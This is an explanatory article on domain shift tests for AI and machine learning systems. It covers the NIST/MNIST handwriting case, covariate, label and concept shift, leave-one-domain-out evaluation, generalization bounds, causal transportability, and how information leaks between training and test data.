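# Domain Shift Tests: Evaluating AI Systems on Held-Out Deployment Settings

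## What a domain shift test is

A domain shift test measures how well an AI system works on data from places, periods or people that its developers did not use to build it. For example, they might train a model on scans from four hospitals and then score it on scans from a fifth. Researchers call each source of data a *domain*. A domain can be a hospital, a country, a year, a code repository or a website, as long as its data have their own distribution. Developers more commonly test a machine learning model by shuffling all the available data, setting a random part aside and scoring the model on that part. A model can do very well on this random part and much worse on a new domain. An early and well-documented case is a handwriting recognition competition that the US Census Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 1992.

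### The NIST competition and MNIST

The Census Bureau wanted to know whether machines could read hand-printed characters well enough to process census forms. NIST sent the competitors a training collection written by 2,100 of the Bureau's field workers, and later a test collection written by 500 high school students in class. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues recall in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that many competitors had error rates below 1% on validation data drawn from the training collection but did much worse on the test. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) report in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* that about half of the systems misread more than 5% of the test digits. A person who read 10,000 of the same digits misread about 1.6%.

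Part of the trouble was that students wrote the European seven, with a bar through the stem, far more often than Census workers did. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training digits, its error rate fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. The forms in the two collections were also cut into single characters by different software. The program used on the Census workers' forms failed on a larger share of characters. If those were the worst-written ones, the training collection was missing its hardest examples.

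NIST then trained a simple classifier on digits from 450 writers in one source and tested it on digits from other writers in both sources. The classifier labels a digit by its resemblance to the training digits.

| Training digits | Error on Census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Wilkinson and colleagues put little weight on the absolute error rates, since nobody had tuned the classifier, but the pattern is informative. The classifier trained on Census workers' digits had an error rate 5.1 percentage points higher on students' digits than on Census workers'. Part of that gap arose because students' digits are harder to read. Even a classifier trained on students misread 3.8% of them, 2.1 points more than the Census classifier misread on its own source. The other 3.0 points came from training on the wrong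 group. Training on students and testing on Census workers added only 1.8 points of error. The NIST report concludes that the students' writing was more varied and contained most of what the Census workers wrote, while the reverse did not hold.

LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories responded by removing the shift from the data. Their methods for matching the size of a model to the amount of training data assumed a single distribution, so they mixed the sources. They put digits from 250 of the students in a new training set and digits from the other 250 in a new test set, then filled up both with Census workers' digits. The resulting dataset, MNIST, became one of the most widely used benchmarks in machine learning. Its training set has 30,000 digits from each source and its usual test set has 5,000 from each. LeCun, Cortes and Burges state in *The MNIST Database* that no writer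 appears in both sets. MNIST therefore tests a model on new writers from the same two groups it was trained on. It cannot show how well a model trained only on Census workers' digits would read students' digits, which the competition had measured by accident.

### Terms

MNIST also shows that the choice of domain depends on the question. Its test digits come from unseen domains if each writer is a domain, but not if each of the two groups of writers is one. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for studying domain shifts, defines a domain *d* as a fixed probability distribution P_d over inputs *x* and correct answers *y*. Its domains include 5 hospitals, 323 wildlife cameras, 2,586 writers of product reviews and 8,421 code repositories.

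Developers normally divide their data into three parts, which *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes as follows. Developers use the *training set* to fit the model's parameters. They use the *validation set* to follow the learning, catch a model that is memorizing its training data, and choose between versions. They leave the *test set* untouched until training is over. If they split the data at random, the test gives an *in-domain score*, which is the model's performance on new examples from the domains it was trained on.

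A random split assumes that training, test and future examples are all drawn independently from one distribution. If so, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) explain in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, the average loss on the test examples is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. They also point out that developers routinely break this assumption by training models on past data and deploying them in the future.

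A domain shift test takes its test examples from a *held-out domain* instead of a random split. The developers use nothing from that domain in training, tuning or model selection. The system's score on these examples is the *out-of-domain score*. The *generalization gap* is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score, or the reverse when the scores are error rates. For NIST's Census-trained classifier, the gap was the 5.1 points above, and the change of training group explained only 3.0 of them. Developers with several domains can hold out each in turn, a procedure called leave-one-domain-out. Whether the result generalizes to further domains depends on the *population of domains* from which the tested and future domains are assumed to come.

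### Unseen domains and a changed mix of known ones

Deployment can differ from training even when it contains no new domain. Koh and colleagues describe both cases with one formula. The training data are a mixture of domains,

P_train = Σ q_d P_d,

where q_d is the share of domain *d*. The test data are a mixture of the same form with other shares. A domain shift test in the strict sense gives every training domain a share of zero in the test data. In what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training and only the shares have moved.

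For unseen domains, the usual aim is a low average error across the test data. For known domains in new proportions, the usual aim is a low error in the worst domain, because an average can hide a high error in a domain that was rare in training. Koh and colleagues describe a model that classifies land use from satellite images. It was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, although both regions were in its training data. Real problems often combine the two cases. The satellite test, for example, covers the same regions as the training data but later years.

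### What can change between domains

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the three standard kinds of shift. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, but the same input still has the same answer. In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer changes, but the kinds of inputs that go with each answer stay the same. In *concept shift*, the relationship between inputs and answers changes, so the same input now has a different answer.

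One medical study contains an example of each. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on mammograms from Duke University and tested it on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells detection software.

The inputs changed between Duke and Emory because the scanners did, and the same tumor produces different pixels on different manufacturers' machines. At Duke, 63 of the 78 test images came from General Electric machines and the other 15 from Hologic machines. At Emory, all 103 images came from Hologic machines.

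Outcome rates differed greatly. At Duke 36 of 78 images showed a malignant mass, at Emory 27 of 103 did, and in the iCAD data 447 of 449 cases were malignant. Suppose a model whose probabilities are accurate at Duke's malignancy rate gives an image a 50% chance of malignancy. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds of malignancy are 36 to 42 at Duke and 27 to 76 at Emory, about 0.41 times as high. If malignant and benign masses look the same in both places, the right probability for that image at Emory is about 29%. The model would still give 50%, overstating the risk solely because malignancy is less common in the Emory data.

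The model predicts how the edge of a mass looks as well as whether the mass is malignant. The link between images and edge labels changed across sources because of who labeled the images. One radiologist labeled all the Duke images, while several labeled the images at each of the other sources. Radiologists disagree moderately often about edges, so an edge labeled indistinct at one source may be labeled sharply bounded at another. The malignancy labels didn't have this problem because they came from biopsies.

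Each kind of shift has a different remedy. If only the inputs have changed, a model can be used unchanged as long as its training data covered the sort of inputs it now receives; Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees its behavior beyond them. If the outcome rate has changed, anyone who knows the new rate can correct for it with the arithmetic above. If people label the data differently, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than calibrating the labels or relabeling some of the data. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that these shifts occur together more often than not. It gives the example of a study with new eligibility criteria, which may change the inputs, the outcome rate, and the link between inputs and outcomes at once. A low out-of-domain score alone is not enough to identify which kind of shift caused it.

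### AUC and rank correlation

Many medical studies report performance as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the main mammogram model, AUC on malignancy fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, though the confidence intervals overlap. AUC on the edges of masses fell from 0.95 to 0.63. The larger drop is consistent with the change of annotators, but the scanners and patients changed too, and the study cannot separate their effects.

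AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability a model gives would not change it. This makes AUC convenient for comparing domains with different outcome rates, but AUC does not detect the kind of error in the 50% example. It also needs enough cases of both classes. The iCAD data had only two benign cases, so each determined half of the AUC, and Moffett and colleagues rightly treat that figure as nearly uninformative.

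Rank correlation measures whether the systems that do best in one domain also do best in another. It is 1 when two sets of scores put the systems in the same order, −1 when the order is reversed, and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Every system's score can fall without changing the order. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that had been lost for decades and tested familiar classifiers on them. A convolutional network that misread 0.82% of the official test digits misread 1.08% of the recovered ones, but the order of the classifiers broadly held, and the settings that were best on the old digits were mostly still the best. Yadav and Bottou attribute this to testing all the classifiers on the same digits, so that a difference of four errors in 10,000 can be enough to distinguish two of them. However, the recovered digits came from the same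 writers' collection as the official ones, so the result is evidence about an overused test set and doesn't show whether the order would hold in a new domain.

### Testing on a domain and adapting to it

A domain shift test differs from *domain adaptation*, in which developers use data from the new domain to adjust the model. According to *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a test of generalization allows no examples from the target domain during training, while adaptation typically uses examples without their answers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds transfer learning, which uses examples with answers. All three situations can arise in one application. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) covers models that predict harmful vibration in oil and gas drilling, where each well is a domain. A company may have no data from the next well,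 only sensor readings, or sensor readings with a few measured outcomes.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the difference with sepsis prediction in intensive care. A model trained on patients from 2008–2010 did worse on patients from 2017–2019 than on patients from its training period. Per 100 admissions, it missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis and raised 7 more false alarms among the other 89. The later period was a held-out domain for that model. It was not held out for another model, whose training data included 1,500 unlabeled patient records from 2017–2019. The extra records helped little here, since that model missed about as many sepsis cases as one trained in the ordinary way on 2008–2016.

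Small uses of data from the new domain are easy to overlook. Moffett and colleagues used images from 100 Emory patients to choose how much surrounding tissue to include in the model's input. They chose the same amount as in the original Duke work, so this probably did no harm, but Emory was not quite a held-out domain under the strict definition.

### Where the design is used, and why software is a harder fit

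The oldest large use of domain shift tests is in medicine, where a hospital wants to know whether a model built elsewhere will work on its own patients. Tests on later periods check whether a model keeps working as the world changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that the share of patients setting off a sepsis alert rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases to 21% in the three weeks after. Tests on new users check whether a system works for people whose writing or habits are new to it. Tests on new software measure whether a coding model or an agent can work with a repository, database, website or set of tools that was absent from its training.

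This test design fits software less well because software domains can differ in structure. Koh and colleagues note that training and test domains are typically similar, and that this similarity makes the problem tractable. Two hospitals may own different scanners, but both produce images of the same organ for the same task. Two databases may have no table or column in common, and a query that is correct for one may be impossible to run on the other. Such a *structural difference* changes what the inputs, actions or correct answers can be, whereas the three shifts above change how often each occurs or which answer goes with which input. The code dataset in *WILDS* avoids much of this problem because its task is to complete a line of code and every repository supplies the same kind of text. A language model can likewise read any database layout written out as text, but this common format does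 not make the databases similar. A good score on ten databases is weaker evidence about an eleventh if the eleventh is structured differently.

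## What a score on unseen domains can estimate

Predicting the score on an eleventh database from scores on ten others requires an assumption about how the eleventh relates to them. People usually assume that all eleven come from the same population of domains. The ten scores then estimate the average score over that population, and standard statistical methods can be used to calculate the uncertainty of the estimate. Other approaches compare the tested domains with one particular new domain, using unlabeled data from it or knowledge of what has changed. These also require assumptions, some of which can't be checked without correct answers from the new domain.

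### The population of domains

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, describe the data as the result of two draws. A distribution μ produces domains, and each domain P then produces examples (x, y). Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, trace this two-stage model to work that Baxter published in 1997 and 2000. For a model *f*, the target is the expected error

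R(f) = E_{P∼μ} [ E_{(x,y)∼P} [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ],

where the loss ℓ might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The inner expectation is the model's error in one domain and the outer one averages over domains. A hospital counts in this average according to how likely μ is to produce it, so a small hospital can weigh as much as a large one. (Blanchard and his coauthors also let the model see unlabeled inputs from the new domain before it predicts, which the formula above leaves out.)

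An evaluator who tests a finished model on N held-out domains can estimate R(f) by averaging the N errors. Leave-one-domain-out also averages errors over held-out domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) notes that this method assumes that the training and test domains come from one distribution over domains, and that the goal is the best expected performance under that distribution. However, leave-one-domain-out trains N different models, each on N − 1 domains, so its average describes the training method rather than any single model.

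The population is easier to define for some kinds of domain than for others. A researcher could list every hospital in a country and pick some at random, although in practice studies often use the hospitals that agreed to take part. For websites, weighting the draw by traffic gives a very different population from giving every site the same chance, and neither population includes interfaces that have not been designed yet.

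### Why the number of domains matters most

Suppose a model's error rate averages 10% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between hospitals. An evaluator tests it on N randomly chosen hospitals with n patients each. The variance of the measured average is

τ²/N + σ²/(Nn),

where τ is the standard deviation between hospitals and σ² is the typical variance of a single patient's result within a hospital. More patients per hospital shrink only the part with σ². The standard errors work out as follows.

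| Hospitals | Patients in each | Total patients | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 1.3 points |

A hundred times as many patients from the same five hospitals barely help, while four times as many hospitals halve the standard error.

The same limit applies to learning. Blanchard and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average error on N training domains, with n examples each, can be from R(f). It holds with probability 1 − δ for every model in a family of limited complexity at once. With the constants collected into A, B and C, the bound is

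A·((log N + log(1/δ))/n)^{α/2} + B/√N + C·√(log(1/δ)/N),

where α is a smoothness constant between 0 and 1. The part with n in it comes from having to estimate each domain's distribution of inputs from a sample, and it vanishes as n grows. The two parts with √N do not change, however many examples each domain supplies. Halving them takes four times as many domains.

Their experiment shows that real data can have many examples per domain but few domains. The task was to identify lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, in blood samples from 35 people. Each person is a domain, since the distribution of cell measurements varies from person to person. Each sample had between 10,000 and 100,000 cells, but the researchers had only ten people to train on and used 1,000 cells from each. A classifier trained on the pooled cells misclassified 1.41% of cells in the training data and 2.32% in the other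 25 people. Their own method, which adjusts to the new person's unlabeled cells, had error rates of 1.32% and 2.29%. Some of the increase may be ordinary overfitting, because the lower rates were measured on the training data rather than on new cells from the same ten people.

The number of examples still matters when it is small. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives an inverse relationship between the number of training domains and the number of examples needed from each. A team that doubles its number of hospitals could use about half as many patients from each. With a fixed labeling budget, this favors many small domains over a few large ones.

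An average over domains can also hide failures. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors in the rest. They set a stricter goal, an error of at most τ in nearly every domain:

Pr_{P∼μ} [ error of f in P ≤ τ ] ≥ 1 − γ.

(Here τ is a threshold on the error and γ is the share of domains allowed to exceed it.) The number of training domains this takes depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of splitting it into two groups, some model in the family does well in every domain in one group and badly in every domain in the other. The dimension is the size of the largest such set. It is 1 when all the domains are similar enough. When it is large, success in some domains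 implies little about the others. Dwork and her coauthors prove that the number of domains needed matches this dimension up to logarithmic factors, provided some model in the family does acceptably well in every domain.

An evaluator with a finished model can use a simpler calculation to see how much testing this goal takes. If the model would fail on a share γ of the population's domains, the chance that it passes on all of N randomly chosen domains is (1 − γ)^N. After five passes out of five, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the model would pass on at least 90% of domains takes 29 passes in a row.

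### Five hospitals in Beijing

We can work through these calculations with a recent medical study. *Prediction of severe sepsis-associated acute kidney injury incorporating immune-inflammatory profiles* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts which intensive care patients with sepsis will develop severe kidney injury within a week. The data came from 1,715 patients at five hospitals, with 160 to 601 patients at each. The model's AUC was 0.912 on a random fifth of the patients. In a leave-one-domain-out test, the AUCs at the five hospitals were 0.884, 0.875, 0.951, 0.887 and 0.904.

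The mean is 0.900, only 0.012 below the in-domain score. The paper gives an interval of 0.863 to 0.938 around the mean. Its abstract calls this a range, but the five scores actually range from 0.875 to 0.951. The published figures match a standard 95% confidence interval for a mean. The five scores have a standard deviation *s* of 0.0303, and the t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.776, so the interval is

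0.900 ± 2.776 × 0.0303/√5 = 0.900 ± 0.038.

This interval expresses uncertainty about the average over a population of hospitals like these. A sixth hospital wants to know its own AUC, which will differ from the average just as the five did. A prediction interval includes that variation as well:

0.900 ± 2.776 × 0.0303 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.900 ± 0.092,

or about 0.81 to 0.99. Guo and colleagues also pooled all the held-out predictions and calculated one AUC over all the patients, with an even narrower interval.

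| What the interval is for | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC over all pooled patients | 0.883 | 0.868 to 0.898 |
| Average AUC over hospitals | 0.900 | 0.863 to 0.938 |
| AUC at one new hospital | 0.900 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

Neither of the narrower intervals is meant to cover individual hospitals, so it is no contradiction that the best hospital's 0.951 falls outside both. Testing more hospitals would shrink the width of the interval for the average toward zero, but the interval for a new hospital would stop shrinking at about ±0.06 if the standard deviation stayed the same.

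The prediction interval depends on three assumptions. One is that the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any scores, there is no reason to expect the new hospital to do better or worse than any of the five. All five are academic referral centers in Beijing that followed one protocol for immune measurements and used antibodies from the same production lots. Another Beijing teaching hospital that joined the study might well be exchangeable with them. A rural hospital with a different laboratory probably would not be, in which case the interval would not apply to it.

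The calculation also treats the five scores as independent, which is not quite true because any two of the five models shared three training hospitals. The study also describes selecting the model's nine predictors once, using patients from all five hospitals. The held-out hospitals may therefore have influenced the models tested on them, which would make the scores slightly too high.

Finally, the t distribution method assumes that AUCs are roughly normally distributed across hospitals. Five values are too few to check this, and an AUC cannot exceed 1, so a symmetric interval that reaches 0.99 is suspect. The same calculation on the log-odds of the AUC, which have no upper limit, gives an interval of 0.73 to 0.97. A single hospital can also change the interval considerably. Without the hospital that scored 0.951, the original method would have given an interval of 0.84 to 0.93, which would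 have excluded that score.

Judging by the confidence intervals that Guo and colleagues report for each hospital, sampling noise from small patient samples accounts for about a third of the variance between the five scores. The model's true AUC would therefore vary somewhat less between hospitals than the measured AUC does. Even so, the data support the claim that AUC is probably above 0.8 at a similar hospital better than they support the paper's claim of robustness across institutions.

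### A bound for one particular target

Sometimes the developers know which new domain they care about and have unlabeled data from it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for this case that needs no population of domains. It concerns a source domain S, where the developers have correct answers, and a target domain T, where they do not. For every model *h* in a family H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

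ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ.

The left side, ε_T(h), is the model's error rate in the target. The term ε_S(h) on the right is its error rate in the source, which the developers can estimate from ordinary held-out examples.

D(S, T) measures how different the source and target inputs are. Any two models in the family disagree with each other at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and D is twice the largest difference between those rates for any pair. This matters because two models that agree on almost every source input look equally good there. If they disagree on many target inputs, at least one of them must often be wrong in the target, and source data can't be used to tell which.

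D can be estimated without knowing the correct answers for any inputs. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is wrong a fraction *e* of the time on equal numbers of each, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 2 when it is always right. This method estimates a simpler quantity that is never larger than D, so it can make the domains look closer than they are. They tried it on models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target. Models trained on product types farther from clothing by this estimate made more errors on clothing reviews.

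The square root accounts for having only *m* unlabeled inputs from each domain. The VC dimension *v* measures how flexible the family of models is. In the review experiments, *v* was 1,601 and there were at least 5,000 unlabeled reviews of each product type. At 95% confidence and with *m* = 5,000, this part of the bound alone is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues say they had far too little data to get meaningful numbers. They use the theory to predict which sources will transfer better, and it worked for that purpose.

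The last term, λ, is the lowest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single model in the family can reach. If some model does well in both domains, λ is small. Under concept shift, λ can be large even when the inputs look identical. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target domain to measure error there. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of those answers would not need to adapt a model from another domain. For the reviews, they treated λ as negligible because a classifier that gives positive words positive weight should work for any product. That is a sensible judgment about language, but they could not have measured λ from unlabeled reviews. They also extend the theory to several source domains at once, and each version of the bound keeps a term like λ.

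### A cue that reverses

A made-up example shows how much can depend on λ. Suppose every hospital in a study scans its sick patients on a portable machine and its healthy patients on a fixed one. The portable machine leaves a visible mark on each image. Half the patients are sick. A model that always answers "sick" when it finds the mark, and only then, is right every time. Developers who hold out each hospital in turn get a perfect score on all of them, whether there are five hospitals or five hundred.

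The next hospital uses its portable machine for routine screening of healthy people and its fixed machine for the sick. Half its patients are sick, as before, so half its images still have the mark. If the model uses only the mark, it is wrong every time, and nothing in the unlabeled data reveals a change.

In the bound, the source error is 0, and D is also 0 because the inputs have the same distribution in the old and new hospitals. The model that follows the mark has an error rate of 0 in the old hospitals and 1 in the new one, the opposite model has 1 and 0, and a model that always gives the same answer has ½ in each. The two rates add up to 1 for every option, so λ is 1. Setting sampling error aside, the bound therefore equals the error rate in the new hospital of the model that follows the mark. But nobody could have used the bound as a warning, because calculating λ requires diagnoses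 from the new hospital.

No finite set of past domains can guarantee how a model will perform in the next one. For any set of hospitals where a model has passed, we can describe another where the cue it relies on reverses. If the tested hospitals are a random sample from a population, we can estimate how often the model would fail in that population. For example, if it passes in all 50 sampled hospitals, we can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 6% of the population, though the next hospital could still be one of those. If the 50 were chosen for convenience, the results don't justify the 6% bound.

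Unlabeled data from the new hospital may show that something has changed without showing what. Suppose the images also contain a clinical sign that agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time. The mark and the sign then agree in 80% of images from the old hospitals, but in only 20% from the new one. A careful developer would notice this drop, but it has two possible explanations. Either the mark has reversed and the sign is still right 80% of the time, or the mark is still always right and the sign is now wrong 80% of the time. Both produce the same unlabeled images. The developer should switch to the sign under the first explanation, but doing so under the second would make the system wrong on 80% of images.

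Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed for comparing training methods includes *Colored MNIST*, an artificial dataset with a related problem. The domain affects which label goes with an image, and this misleads methods that try to learn the link between image and label directly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that, without data from the test domain, a developer has to assume that something stays the same across domains, but choosing what to assume is difficult.

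### What causal knowledge adds

A doctor could resolve the puzzle of the mark and the sign without any new diagnoses. The mark depends on which machine a hospital uses for which patients, and another hospital may choose differently. The disease produces the sign, and there is no reason to expect it to do so differently at another hospital. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a formal method for using this sort of knowledge to determine when an experimental result from one population can be carried over to another, a property they call *transportability*.

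Their main example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the solution is to reweight the results by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

Here *z* is age, do(x) means the experimenters assign treatment *x*, *y* is the outcome, and the asterisk marks New York. Suppose the treatment works for 80% of younger patients and 50% of older ones. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are younger, it works for 71% there. If 40% of people in New York are younger, it should work for 62% there.

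Suppose nobody recorded age and *z* is language proficiency, which is related to age but has no effect on the treatment or the outcome. The two cities again differ in *z*. If they differ because New Yorkers acquire the skill at a younger age, and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged and reweighting would make it wrong. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs reweighting. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded data can be identical in the two cases. In their third example, *z* is a biological marker that the treatment changes, such as cholesterol, and the correction requires a different formula.

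They use *selection diagrams* to keep track of such differences. These are causal diagrams, with arrows from causes to effects, in which an extra node points to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. If no such node points to a variable, its mechanism is assumed to be the same. In the hospital example, the node would point to the choice of machine and not to the clinical sign. The rules of causal inference then determine whether a result can be transported and by what formula. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) applies the same diagrams to prediction, with the aim of evaluating a given classifier's average loss in an unseen domain.

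The method makes assumptions explicit, but someone still has to supply them, and Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that it requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does. If every variable might have a different mechanism, nothing can be transferred between populations. The basic method also assumes that both populations share one causal diagram, which is reasonable for patients in two cities. It helps less when domains differ in structure, as with two databases that have no columns in common and therefore no shared variables to put in a diagram.

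### Bounds when relevant variables are unobserved

With language models, it is especially hard to list what might differ, because text reflects so many things about its author and purpose. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) instead try to bound the effect of the differences left out. They start from a standard adjustment for estimating performance on new, unlabeled texts. It gives more weight to labeled texts that resemble the new ones, and combines this with a second model that predicts the loss on each text. The adjustment can only use what a numerical representation of the text captures, so it misses facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and details that the representation drops.

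If L is the adjusted estimate of the loss, their worst case is

L + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

Developers can calculate σ and ν from the data they have. σ is large when the representation predicts the loss poorly, and ν is large when some labeled texts need very heavy weights. The other three quantities describe the missing information. C_Y measures how well it explains the loss, C_D measures how well it explains the difference between the new texts and the old, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are correlated. Missing information is harmful only if it explains both the loss and the difference between the texts. With an adjusted loss of 0.20, σ = 0.4, ν = 1.1 and ρ·C_Y·C_D = 0.1, the worst-case loss would be 0.244.

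Data cannot reveal ρ, C_Y or C_D unless it includes answers from the new domain. Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking them by hiding some available features, measuring how much difference that makes, and assuming that the information that is actually missing is about as important. This is more disciplined than a guess, but it still relies on the missing information being similar to the available features.

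Lin and colleagues tested the approach on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The source was MATH, a set of high school competition problems that the model had probably seen in training, and the targets were two altered versions of it. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the solution. The standard adjustment overestimated performance on both, and by more when the logic had changed. The worst-case figure reached the true performance once the assumed strength of the missing information was high enough. They could identify that strength only because they had the correct answers for the altered problems.

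The right strength also varies greatly between tasks. In two further experiments, they trained models to minimize the worst case. For rating the emotional tone of sentences, the benefit peaked when ρ·C_Y·C_D was about 0.8. For detecting hate speech, with training on Reddit and testing on the social network Gab, it peaked at about 0.06, roughly 13 times lower. In both tasks, performance eventually fell as the assumption became more pessimistic.

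The bound holds under two conditions. First, the expected loss must be the same in both domains given all the relevant information, including what is missing. Second, every combination of text and missing information that occurs in the new domain must have had some chance of occurring in the old one. The hospital with the reversed mark breaks the second condition. The missing information is the hospital's rule for choosing a machine, and no hospital in the study used the opposite rule, so the worst case has no finite limit. A website whose controls work differently from any in the training data raises the same problem.

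## How to split the data and measure the loss

The estimates in the previous section can be wrong if evaluators divide the data badly or compare the out-of-domain score with the wrong baseline. If developers use any data from a held-out domain while building a system, its out-of-domain score will probably be too high. The generalization gap will exaggerate the effect of the shift if the held-out domain is inherently harder than the training domains.

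### Leave-one-domain-out, step by step

An evaluator with N domains can proceed as follows.

1. Decide what counts as a domain and assign every record to one. Keep records that belong together, such as all the scans of one patient, in the same domain.
2. Hold out one domain. Also set aside some examples from each of the other N − 1 domains for the in-domain score.
3. Develop the system on the remaining data. This includes rescaling inputs, filling in missing values, selecting predictors, choosing settings and training.
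4. Score the finished system once on the held-out domain and once on the examples set aside from the others.
5. Go back to step 2 with the next domain and start from nothing, until every domain has had its turn.
6. Report all N out-of-domain scores, with their mean and spread.
7. To build a system for use, apply the same recipe to all N domains.

Step 7 produces a new system, and no held-out domain remains to test it.

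The procedure can take a lot of computation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used it to compare nine training methods on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and held-out domain, and ran the whole study three times because a lucky search can make one method look better than another. This required training 45,900 neural networks.

With hundreds of domains, a single random split works nearly as well as repeating the test with different domains held out. Koh and colleagues assigned 243 of their wildlife cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. With only a few domains, the result depends heavily on which one the evaluator holds out. In their tumor dataset, which covers five hospitals, they tested on the hospital whose images looked the most distinctive. Models trained on three other hospitals averaged 70.3% accuracy there and 84.9% at the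 remaining hospital. Part of the gap arose because Koh and colleagues used the remaining hospital to decide when to stop training. Even so, the 70.3% probably reflects an unusually difficult hospital.

### How information leaks

A leak can distort the gap in either direction. If information from the held-out domain gets into development, the out-of-domain score rises and the gap looks smaller. If the in-domain test examples are too close to the training examples, the in-domain score rises and the gap looks bigger.

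Data often leaks between the training and test sets through people who appear in both. A patient may visit two hospitals, or a user may write on two websites. An evaluator who holds out one of those hospitals or websites would then be testing the system on someone from its training data. The evaluator can fix this by removing that person's records from one side of the split.

Near-copies cause a similar problem. Wildlife cameras take several almost identical photos each time an animal sets them off. Koh and colleagues kept each burst of photos on one side of the split and chose in-domain test photos from different days than the training photos. Their in-domain test for the tumor dataset is less strict because its patches come from the same 30 tissue slides as the training patches. The 22.9-point gap therefore reflects the difference between familiar and unfamiliar slides as well as the difference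 between hospitals.

Copies of the same example can also appear in different domains. The artificial dataset *Rotated MNIST* creates domains by rotating handwritten digits to different angles. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain, so each test digit also appears in the training data at another angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider this a leak and give every domain its own digits. Pretraining can expose a model to test examples too. Koh and colleagues began their code completion experiments with a model pretrained on CodeSearchNet, a collection of public code that overlaps with their dataset, so they put every repository from that collection in the training set. Developers can only do this if they know what the pretraining data contained.

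Preprocessing can leak information even if the training set contains no held-out examples. If a team rescales a blood test using its average over all the hospitals, the held-out hospital's results affect the system's inputs, even though the team hasn't used that hospital's diagnoses. Selecting predictors using all the data, as the Beijing kidney study seems to have done, is worse because it uses the diagnoses too.

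Finally, each look at the test score gives developers a chance to pick a version that happens to suit the test domain. On the tumor images, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. If accuracy is normally distributed, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a team that reported its best run would report about 80% instead of the mean of 70%. That model may be better at the test hospital, but nobody could have identified it without the hospital's labels, and there is no reason to expect 80% at the next hospital. The same problem affects leave-one-domain-out scores already used to choose settings. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) therefore recommends computing the final score on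 a separate test set.

### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the test data

Even without leaks, the usual gap mixes two things. Write s(A→B) for the score of a system trained on A and tested on B. The usual gap is then

s(train→train) − s(train→test) = [s(train→train) − s(test→test)] + [s(test→test) − s(train→test)].

The first bracket compares two systems, each tested on the domains it was trained on, so it measures how much harder the test domains are. The second bracket keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data, so it measures the loss due to the shift. For NIST's handwritten digits, the two brackets are 2.1 and 3.0 points.

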